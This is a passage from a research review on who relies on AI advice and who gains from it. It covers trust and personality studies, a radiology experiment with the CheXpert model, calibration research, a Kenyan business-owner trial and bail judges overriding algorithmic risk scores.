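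| Jones and colleagues | Factual and reasoning questions, compulsory conversation | Being persuaded | Slightly less |
| *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI* | Loan decisions with AI explanations | Accuracy | None found |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Tasks with an AI assistant | Handing over answers | Less |

Some of these results are compatible because they concern different actions. A person who enjoys thinking might open an AI's answer out of curiosity and then question it, which would be more use but less reliance. Task difficulty also matters, because need for cognition can hardly help someone resist a wrong answer to a question that takes no thought.

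When AI advice is optional, researchers can see who follows it only among the people who asked for it, and those people are not a random sample. If thoughtful people ask only when they are stuck, they may follow the answer as readily as everyone else, and thoughtfulness will appear to have no effect on following advice. Showing everyone the advice avoids this distortion, but it also removes one of the main ways thoughtfulness could protect people, which is by leading them to work without the AI.

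### Trust and attitudes to AI

Attitudes to AI predicted behaviour more strongly than need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), both in Yu and colleagues' experiment on everyday tasks and in Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 1.64 times the odds of consulting the chatbot and 3.47 times the odds of following its wrong answers. If people at one level of trust had an 80% chance of following a wrong answer, people one standard deviation higher would have a 93% chance.

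In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored higher on trust than those who consulted it once or never (4.4 against 3.5), but only 0.2 points lower on need for cognition. The statistical tests of these differences had more than 2,200 degrees of freedom, although there were only 485 participants. This suggests that the tests counted each person several times, which would make both differences look more certain than they are.

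The effect of trust is also hard to interpret because Shaw and Nave measured trust after participants had answered the questions. Participants who noticed that the AI had given a wrong answer had a reason to trust it less, while those who accepted the answer without noticing did not. Low trust may therefore partly result from rejecting the AI's answers. Yu and colleagues also measured attitudes at the end.

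Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for people's opinions first. Participants who believed that conversational AI was usually or always correct had 29% higher odds of opening its verdicts than the other participants, and 41% higher odds of reporting greater reliance. People's prior attitudes thus seem to matter, though probably less than Shaw and Nave's results suggest.

A general readiness to trust is different from a good opinion of one system. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* cites an earlier study in which students with a more trusting disposition followed AI advice more closely. But in *Designing Against Deskilling*, trust in AI predicted neither how often people handed over their answers nor how well they did alone.

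People can also lose trust in an AI and keep following it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had learned that their adviser was wrong every time rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet the adviser still persuaded them in 61% of the final conversations, which covered the questions they had felt least sure about.

### Self-confidence

People tend to rely less on AI when they are confident, whether in their ability generally or in a particular answer. Chong and colleagues, cited by Mei and colleagues, found that self-confidence guided people's decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggestions. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, more confident people were less likely to leave the answer to the AI. Low confidence may also explain part of the buckpassing result, because Mann's earlier research found that buckpassers tend to think poorly of themselves as decision-makers.

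Whether confident people rely on AI more or less can depend on when their confidence is measured. In a pathology study reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants moved about halfway toward the AI's suggestion. Those who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.050), but those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more (0.08, p < 0.001). Confidence measured while people work with the AI may come from the AI itself. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% among people working alone and 77% among those who could consult the chatbot, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

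People who were more confident in a particular answer were less likely to let a language model change it, especially when the answer was right. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments to estimate how often the model would change a participant's answer when the two disagreed. As the participant's confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimate fell from 82% to 60% if the participant was right, but only from 83% to 77% if the participant was wrong.

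Confidence is still an unreliable sign that someone is right. Participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject started with more correct answers but were no better at resisting persuasion.

### The Big Five and decision styles

Many personality researchers describe people by the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative feelings). Mei and colleagues summarise two studies that relate these traits to AI. Cai and colleagues found that conscientious people put more trust in systems that made suggestions both on request and unprompted. Faruk and colleagues found that students in India and Thailand were more likely to use ChatGPT if they scored high on openness, and less likely if they scored high on agreeableness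 or neuroticism.

Neither result shows who follows AI advice. An open-minded student may try ChatGPT often but believe little of what it produces, and a conscientious employee may trust a system and still check its work.

A preliminary study in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared personality traits and decision styles with what people did when they could consult an AI assistant. People with a more rational decision style consulted it more (r = 0.203, p = 0.028), as did those with a more avoidant style (r = 0.207, p = 0.025). Each style accounted for about 4% of the variation in use. No other correlation was significant, including those with personality traits.

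These two correlations could also be chance findings. The researchers compared every trait and style with three kinds of behaviour. If they measured five traits and five styles, they calculated 30 correlations, and one or two would probably fall below p = 0.05 even if none of the traits or styles mattered. A result from Shaw and Nave's first experiment may also be due to chance. People with a strong need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for firm answers over ambiguity, were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (p = 0.036). However, they were not more likely to consult it, and Shaw and Nave did not measure the trait again.

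The finding about rational decision-makers appears to conflict with the survey of executives, in which rational executives were the most reluctant to give up autonomy to an AI. The difference may be due to the kind of help involved. Participants in the 2026 study said the assistant sorted and managed information for them. A methodical person could welcome that but resist an AI that tells them what to choose.

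### How much do traits explain?

In Mei and colleagues' data, vigilance, hypervigilance and buckpassing together explained 0.6% of the variation in whether people opened the AI's verdict. Adding age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI raised the figure to 3.3%. It rose to 47% when the model also gave each person and each food statement its own baseline rate of opening the verdict. Some of that 47% comes from the statements, because people open the verdict more often for hard ones, but people also clearly differed in ways the questionnaires did not measure.

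Background facts predicted behavior at least as well as the psychological scores did. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average had 81% higher odds of opening a verdict than those who rated it above average. In the same model, people who scored six points higher on buckpassing, half the length of the scale, had about 33% higher odds.

*Designing Against Deskilling* found even larger differences between people. After the researchers accounted for the experimental conditions, differences between participants made up 82% of the remaining variation in how often they handed over their answers (on the statistical model's log-odds scale). If the typical participant handed over half of their answers, about half of all participants would hand over either fewer than 7% or more than 93%.

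People can differ greatly in how they use AI advice even if questionnaires predict those differences poorly. The questionnaires measure how someone usually decides, across jobs, purchases and relationships. Whether that person opens a chatbot for a nutrition question may depend more on what they know about food, how well the last chatbot worked for them and how much of a hurry they are in. Watching someone work with an AI for a few minutes may therefore be a better guide to how they will treat its next recommendation than a personality questionnaire.

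### Is a person's reliance stable?

Within a single sitting, people are fairly consistent in whether they use AI, even across different kinds of task. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, participants each had four tasks and used AI on 47% of them. If everyone had the same 47% chance of using it on each task, about 5% of participants would have used it for all four and 8% for none. Instead, 17.5% used it for all four and 20.7% for none.

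This consistency need not come from a lasting trait, because using AI can itself lead to more use. In their third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 592 participants to complete two tasks with AI and others to complete two without it. Everyone then chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had been made to use AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked without it. Because the groups were random, personality could not have caused the gap. In the same way, an early choice to use AI, made for a trivial reason, could become a habit for the rest of a session and make someone look like a consistent AI user.

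Yu and colleagues measured this carryover immediately, so it may fade by the next day. Mei, Jones and their colleagues also observed people in only one sitting. To show that reliance is a stable trait, researchers would need to test the same people on another day with a different task and check whether the heavy users still relied heavily on AI. They have reason to expect at least some change, because Mei and colleagues regard decision-making patterns as responses to stress that vary with the situation. Someone who leaves a frightening medical choice to others may insist on making an easy one alone.

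### Do traits predict accuracy or only use?

Whether following AI makes a person more accurate depends on how accurate the AI is. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to a chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when the chatbot was wrong. Based on those figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would improve people's average score. The experiment's chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it scored slightly higher overall than people without it (about 51% against 46%), despite their cognitive surrender.

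The more people trusted AI, the more their scores depended on whether the chatbot was right. In the pooled data, the odds ratio between their performance with a right and a wrong chatbot was 2.81 times as large for each additional standard deviation of trust. Trust therefore increases both the potential benefit of a good system and the potential harm of a bad one.

Need for cognition and fluid intelligence instead predicted a smaller gap, with multipliers of 0.83 and 0.69. The gap could be smaller because people who scored higher on these traits were better at spotting wrong answers, or because they ignored more of the chatbot's answers, including the right ones.

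Shaw and Nave made people better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones by changing their incentives and feedback. In their third experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and to learn immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%.

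## Do experience and skill explain who gains from the same AI?

Most participants in the experiments on psychological traits were members of the public solving puzzles and answering general-knowledge questions. Professionals also bring training and experience to a decision, and these might be better than personality at predicting who benefits from AI advice. It is hard to guess whether weaker or stronger professionals would gain more, because a weak radiologist makes more mistakes for an AI to correct, while a strong one may be better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

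Researchers measure the benefit of AI advice as a treatment effect, the change it causes in a person's performance. Much of what they know about how this effect varies among professionals comes from one radiology experiment, whose data several teams have reanalysed.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and about 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and some with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

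The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the AI and the radiologists against the average opinion of five chest specialists, who saw the clinical history as well as the X-ray. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists, who may sometimes have been wrong.

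By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of a typical radiologist's judgement and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

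Open distrust of the AI does not seem to explain the missing gain. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference to how they responded to the AI. Shaw and Nave had more success with payment in their puzzle experiment, but they also told people after each question whether their answer was right.

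Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI gave a condition a very low probability, radiologists who saw its prediction became more accurate. When it gave a probability near the middle of the range, they became less accurate. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would not lose accuracy this way, because an uninformative prediction would leave their judgement unchanged.

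### Counting the same shadow twice

To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the log-odds model from the report's first section to readings of the same patients with and without the AI. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, but the low weight on the AI could not by itself have made anyone less accurate. The losses came from a second error, called signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen.

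Suppose that 10% of patients who have a certain X-ray have a particular condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI, given the same image, puts it at 40%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is strong evidence for the condition, because it raises the odds sixfold, from 1:9 (the 10% base rate) to 2:3. If the radiologist treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would multiply her own even odds by six and arrive at 86%.

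But her estimate already takes the shadow into account. Suppose the AI usually gives about 60% when a shadow is clear enough for her to say 50%. Its 40% would then suggest that this shadow is less worrying than it looks to her. If past records show that 35% of patients with these two estimates had the condition, she should lower hers to 35%.

| How she uses the AI's 40% | Final odds | Final probability |
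|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 50% |
| Allows for the overlap correctly | 0.54 | 35% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 6 | 86% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 1.59 | 61% |

The last row uses the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, while the other figures are invented. She moves in the wrong direction, from 50% to 61%, even though she gives the AI far too little weight. The underweighting makes her error smaller. If a trainer persuaded her to give the AI full weight without explaining the overlap, she would move from 61% to 86%.

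The real radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own probabilities on average, although the researchers calculated that it should have lowered them. The researchers estimated that a radiologist who overlooked the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. In another 25.1%, overlooking the overlap would not make them overshoot, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, they could move in the right direction but too far, and their error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often each situation occurred, these changes nearly cancel out.

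Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists might revise their estimates only upwards because they are reluctant to rule out a disease, perhaps for fear of being sued. That would explain the higher probabilities in the middle range, but not why radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

The researchers do not claim to know why radiologists overlooked the overlap. They also did not register this part of their analysis in advance, so the evidence for these two errors is more exploratory than the evidence that average accuracy did not improve.

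### Which radiologists gained?

On the two main findings that Agarwal and colleagues studied, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. In 2024, Feiyang Yu and several members of the original team looked for characteristics that would identify them in advance. They examined 140 of the radiologists and all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions.

Yu's team measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI increased average error by 1.295 points for the radiologist it harmed most and reduced it by 1.440 points for the one it helped most. Without the AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For a radiologist with an error of 10, the middle of that range, the most extreme effects would mean about 13% more error or 14% less. The effects were larger when radiologists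 judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Some of this spread must be luck, because each radiologist read a limited number of cases. Yu's team therefore pulled the individual estimates towards the average, moving the least reliable ones furthest. After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists who benefited most still gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36. A perfect predictor would have identified these two halves in advance, and their averages differ by 0.83 points.

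Yu's team found that none of three facts from a survey predicted how much the AI helped a radiologist: whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology or had worked with AI tools. When the team combined all three, the radiologists expected to gain more gained 0.07 points on average, and those expected to gain less gained 0.09. These averages have margins of error of about 0.32 points, so experience could still matter a little, but it could hardly account for most of the differences between radiologists.

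Skill did not reliably predict who gained more from the AI either. Radiologists who made larger errors on their own did not gain significantly more or less than those who made smaller ones. But the radiologists who were most accurate without the AI generally remained the most accurate with it, so a hospital that wanted accurate diagnoses would still have good reason to prefer them.

The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more than these characteristics. When the prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.68 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points, although such predictions were rare. The AI could therefore help a radiologist with one patient and mislead the same radiologist about another.

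### How luck can imitate a benefit for weaker workers

Yu's team would have reached a different conclusion about skill if they had used the most obvious analysis, which is to subtract each radiologist's error with the AI from their error without it, then check whether those with larger unaided errors improved more. When the team ran this analysis for comparison, they found a strong association (p < 0.001). Each additional point of unaided error went with 0.31 points of extra benefit.

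This association was an artefact of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, two equally skilled radiologists might both have a long-run average error of 10 points, but average 11 and 9 in their unaided readings because one was unlucky and the other lucky. If they then read new cases with an AI that has no effect on them, each can expect to average 10. The AI will appear to have helped the seemingly weaker radiologist by one point and harmed the seemingly stronger one by the same amount.

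If an AI has no effect, the size of this false association is easy to work out:

slope = variance due to luck ÷ (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

If luck accounts for 30% of the variation in measured errors, each extra point of unaided error will appear to bring 0.3 points of benefit.

Split sampling solves this problem by measuring skill and benefit on separate cases. Researchers might use the unlucky radiologist's first 15 unaided readings to rank her skill, and her next 15 to calculate how much the AI helped. Her bad luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, where her expected error is 10, so her measured benefit will correctly be zero on average. When Yu's team split the cases this way, the association between low skill and benefit was no longer significant.

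Regression to the mean may also affect one of Agarwal and colleagues' results. They report that the AI helped when radiologists had been uncertain without it, and harmed them when they had been confident that a condition was absent. If the study used the same unaided reading to group the cases and as the baseline for measuring change, some of this pattern would appear without any AI, because a radiologist who was unusually hesitant about a healthy patient would probably be less hesitant the next time. This problem does not apply to the finding that the AI helped when it was confident, because chance variation in a radiologist's readings does not change the AI's prediction.

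### Knowing how accurate one is

People can misjudge their own skill, and their opinion of it may affect whether they follow an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) studied both skill and people's opinion of it in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 American online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants in the AI group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

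The other photographs provided a separate measure of each participant's accuracy and calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated on this measure. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. The gain was larger for people who were less accurate on their own. Among equally accurate people, the gain was 1.35 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration. The researchers' model gives the following approximate gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

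| Accuracy without AI | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 points | 7 points |
| High | 5 points | 3 points |

Calibration could help people judge when to follow the AI. Suppose two people are each right about 60% of the photographs. One knows this and readily defers to an AI that she knows is better than most people, while the other believes she is right 85% of the time and overrules it. Consistent with this, Caplin and colleagues found that more confident participants were at a greater disadvantage when the AI was right, and less confident participants were at a greater disadvantage when it was wrong, presumably because they followed it too readily.

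Few people have the most favourable combination, low accuracy and good calibration, because the least accurate participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. The AI still narrowed the gap between participants at the 25th and 75th percentiles of performance from 5.84 percentage points to 3.86. Caplin and colleagues estimate that perfect calibration would have narrowed it further, to 2.30. This estimate assumes that better calibration itself causes people to gain more from the AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI but could not do the same with calibration, so something that accompanies good calibration, such as care in answering, might be the cause. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* was published in Management Science in 2026, and its abstract gives the same main conclusions.

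Martin, who co-wrote that paper, then tested the idea on all 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). To predict the result for one patient, he measured the radiologist's accuracy and calibration on other patients. He scored each diagnosis as either right or wrong. Across the 15 findings, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

Neither accuracy nor calibration significantly predicted how much radiologists gained from the AI when he considered it alone, but both did when he considered them together. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more (p = 0.026). That 0.49-point difference is nearly as large as the average gain from having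 the AI.

Accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated (Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7), so each trait obscured the effect of the other. A highly accurate radiologist had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, but probably also had a better idea of when to listen to it. These two tendencies partly cancelled out when Martin compared radiologists by accuracy alone.

This could help explain why Yu's team found no reliable link with skill, but the evidence is fragile. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance. Neither trait was a significant predictor in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to approximate the group that Yu's team studied, although the estimates pointed in the same directions. The result for calibration was also no longer significant when Martin measured calibration by comparing radiologists' stated probabilities with how often the specialists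 found each condition.

His main measure, which he took from Caplin and colleagues, is also limited because it compares only averages. A radiologist who is 90% confident about every diagnosis and right about 90% of them counts as perfectly calibrated, even if she has no idea which 10% are wrong. To use AI advice well, she would also need to know when she is likely to be wrong.

### What might differ with newer AI

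CheXpert dates from 2019. Radiologists saw only its list of probabilities, with no explanation or marked area on the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues say it is similar to later commercial products, but they leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

A more accurate AI would not necessarily remove these errors. A radiologist who gave a better AI the same low weight would waste more useful information. If the newer system also used the clinical history, it would share more of the radiologist's evidence, and mistaking its prediction for an independent opinion could become a more serious error. But a system that showed which part of the image had influenced its prediction might help her notice that her own judgment and the prediction relied on the same shadow.

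Generative AI also changes what the user has to do. CheXpert gave radiologists a number to combine with their own. A chatbot may give a business owner ten suggestions, some good and some bad, and the owner has to choose among them.

### Business owners in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a 2023 test of such a system on 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave about half of the owners an AI assistant based on GPT-4, which answered business questions over WhatsApp. The others received training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School. The researchers surveyed everyone about revenue and profit three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards.

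On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect. But when the researchers divided the owners by how well their businesses had been doing beforehand, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while the stronger half may have done more than 15% better. The harm to the weaker half and the difference between the two halves both remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.02 for each). The gain for the stronger half was less certain (p = 0.09). The summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers by the same researchers, gives the 15% gain without mentioning that it is uncertain.

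Regression to the mean cannot easily explain these results. Struggling businesses tend to recover somewhat and successful ones to slip back, with or without the assistant. Otis and colleagues compared weaker businesses that had the assistant with equally weak ones that did not, so natural recovery should be about the same in both groups.

Familiarity with the technology did not seem to matter either. Over a third of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the assistant's effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on the others. Differences between men and women were also not significant.

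The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, reports that stronger owners were more likely to carry out advice specific to their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. Otis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a suggestion to cut prices, which could lower profits, and one to rent out new gaming accessories, which could raise them.

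Otis and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how well owners select and carry out advice. That is plausible, but past performance is an imperfect measure of judgement, since a business may be weak because of a poor location or because its owner has little money to invest. An owner short of money might recognise that new accessories are the better idea and still cut prices, because he can do that today for free. Of the four investors in the first section, he might resemble Dev, who refused because of his circumstances, more than Ben, who gave the AI too little weight. Lending him the money to act on the advice would then help more than teaching him to judge it.

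### When skill raises the gain and when it lowers it

AI advice helped the least accurate participants most in Caplin and colleagues' experiment but harmed the weakest business owners in Kenya. The difference probably lies in how much judgement the advice required. In the photograph task, participants each received one estimate from an AI that was more accurate than almost all of them, so someone with little skill could do well by copying it. The assistant in Kenya offered more suggestions than owners could carry out, and some were harmful. Choosing among them required business sense that a weaker owner may have lacked.

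Skill can also affect whether people use AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, divided agents into five groups by their previous customer ratings. The lowest-rated group used the AI tool 39.3% of the time, and the highest-rated group used it 18.3% of the time. After a company introduces such a tool, its lowest-rated agents could therefore improve more than its highest-rated agents simply because they use it more.

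Two other randomised experiments suggest that using AI well is partly a separate skill. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) conclude that generative AI narrows the gap in task performance between people with more and less education. But performance was substantially higher only when people combined heavy use of the AI with their own sustained effort.

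In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. People with the language model performed better on average. Their ability to draw useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted how much they gained, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants who were poor at this gained little or did worse. The finding is useful for choosing whom to train only if this ability can be measured before people begin the task, because otherwise it means little more than that people who used the AI well benefited from it.

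A person's skill is therefore a good guide to how well they will perform with an AI, at least in radiology, but a poor guide to how much the AI will help them. Skill can raise or lower the gain, depending on whether the person needs to follow good advice or tell it from bad. Years of experience are an even poorer guide, because they measure neither accuracy nor awareness of one's own mistakes. Yu's team recommend testing radiologists with and without the AI, on cases like those they see in practice, before deciding who should have it. Such a test would need enough cases to distinguish a real benefit from luck.

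## What do judges and caseworkers do with the same risk score?

The radiologists were reading X-rays of past patients, so specialists could check their answers. Courts and child-protection agencies rarely have correct answers to check decisions against. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court, so it is hard to tell whether the judge was right to follow or reject an algorithm's advice.

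### From a score to an override

A risk score estimates how likely an event is, based on similar past cases. In American bail decisions, the event is usually pretrial misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

Many of these tools are simple statistical formulas, not machine learning. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. An official answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before or had another case pending, and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for nine factors, with weights that its developers derived from 750,000 past cases.

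A formula can produce a risk score, but policymakers must decide how much risk is acceptable before the score can become a recommendation. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges had previously been this lenient in only 32% of cases. The legislature chose to cover scores below 14. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

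An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. In Kentucky, a judge could override by giving an official a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". This freedom also matters legally, because the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing on the condition that judges keep their discretion, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

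### The selective labels problem

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 commit misconduct. An algorithm would also have released 80, but it would have detained 10 whom she released and released 10 whom she detained. Three of the 10 whom only she released committed misconduct. Whether her overrides did any good depends on how many of the 10 she detained against the algorithm's recommendation would have committed misconduct if released.

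| Number of those 10 who would have committed misconduct | Misconduct rate under the algorithm | Misconduct rate under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% (9 of 80) | 15% (12 of 80) |
| 3 | 15% (12 of 80) | 15% (12 of 80) |
| 10 | 24% (19 of 80) | 15% (12 of 80) |

The court's records fit every row, because people in jail can't miss a court date. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can see. Looking only at the defendants the judge released would not solve it. If she detained the low-scoring defendants who seemed most dangerous, the low-scoring ones she released would make the algorithm look better than it is.

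Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around the problem by studying a court whose rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. In the example, the researchers would look at how other judges treated defendants like the 80 with the lowest scores, whom the algorithm would release. Suppose that judges who release 80% of such defendants see a misconduct rate of 11.5%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. A straight line through these points reaches 12.5% at a release rate of 100%. That is 10 people out of 80, compared with the judge's 12, so her overrides led to more misconduct.

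The method relies on extending the line correctly. In the real data, the line did not have to extend far because at least one judge generally released everyone with a low score, and a more flexible line gave similar results. When the researchers ignored the rota and instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

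### Which bail judges do better than the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points formula gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The 16% of cases with the highest score for a new arrest received a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

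A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about how risky a defendant is, or only because she has a different threshold for release. These judges released anywhere from just over 70% to more than 95% of defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants. A lenient judge who ranked defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm did would override it often, but the defendants she released would have the same misconduct rate as those released by an equally lenient algorithm.

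By this standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The version of the study that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The margin of error is about 28 points, so it is less certain that most judges did worse than random.

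The researchers point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. If they had released all 100, about 15 would have done so. That is a surprisingly small increase for 17 extra releases, which suggests that the judges were often detaining the wrong people.

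The differences in performance between judges were fairly stable. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves after adjusting for statistical noise. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not significantly predict how well a judge performed, and neither did how often the judge overrode the algorithm.

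The one exception was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. This could be due to chance, because the researchers tested eight characteristics and the margin of error was about 23 points. The stronger group is also loosely defined. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of them probably did worse.

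### What the stronger judges did with other information

The formula used facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and stronger and weaker judges treated those facts similarly. The judges differed in how they used information the formula left out. Most of that information came from a written report, which judges usually read before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more lenient than stronger judges towards defendants with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, which did predict misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, weaker judges gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

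Weaker judges also seemed to overreact to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often. Stronger judges' release rate rose by an insignificant 0.2 points over the same period. Both estimates have margins of error of more than 4 points, so the evidence that the two groups reacted differently is only moderate.

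Some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from managing defendants well after release rather than from predicting risk. The stronger judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could do better than the algorithm by ordering it.

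The judges who seemed weaker may also have had different priorities, although the law in this court allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. When the researchers gave more weight to more harmful offences, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A machine-learning algorithm trained on the same facts as the formula would have reduced misconduct by another 0.4 points on average, so the judges gained only a small advantage from being compared with a simple formula.

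### When judges care about more than risk

Sentencing is harder to evaluate because judges may legitimately consider more than future crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but there was no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

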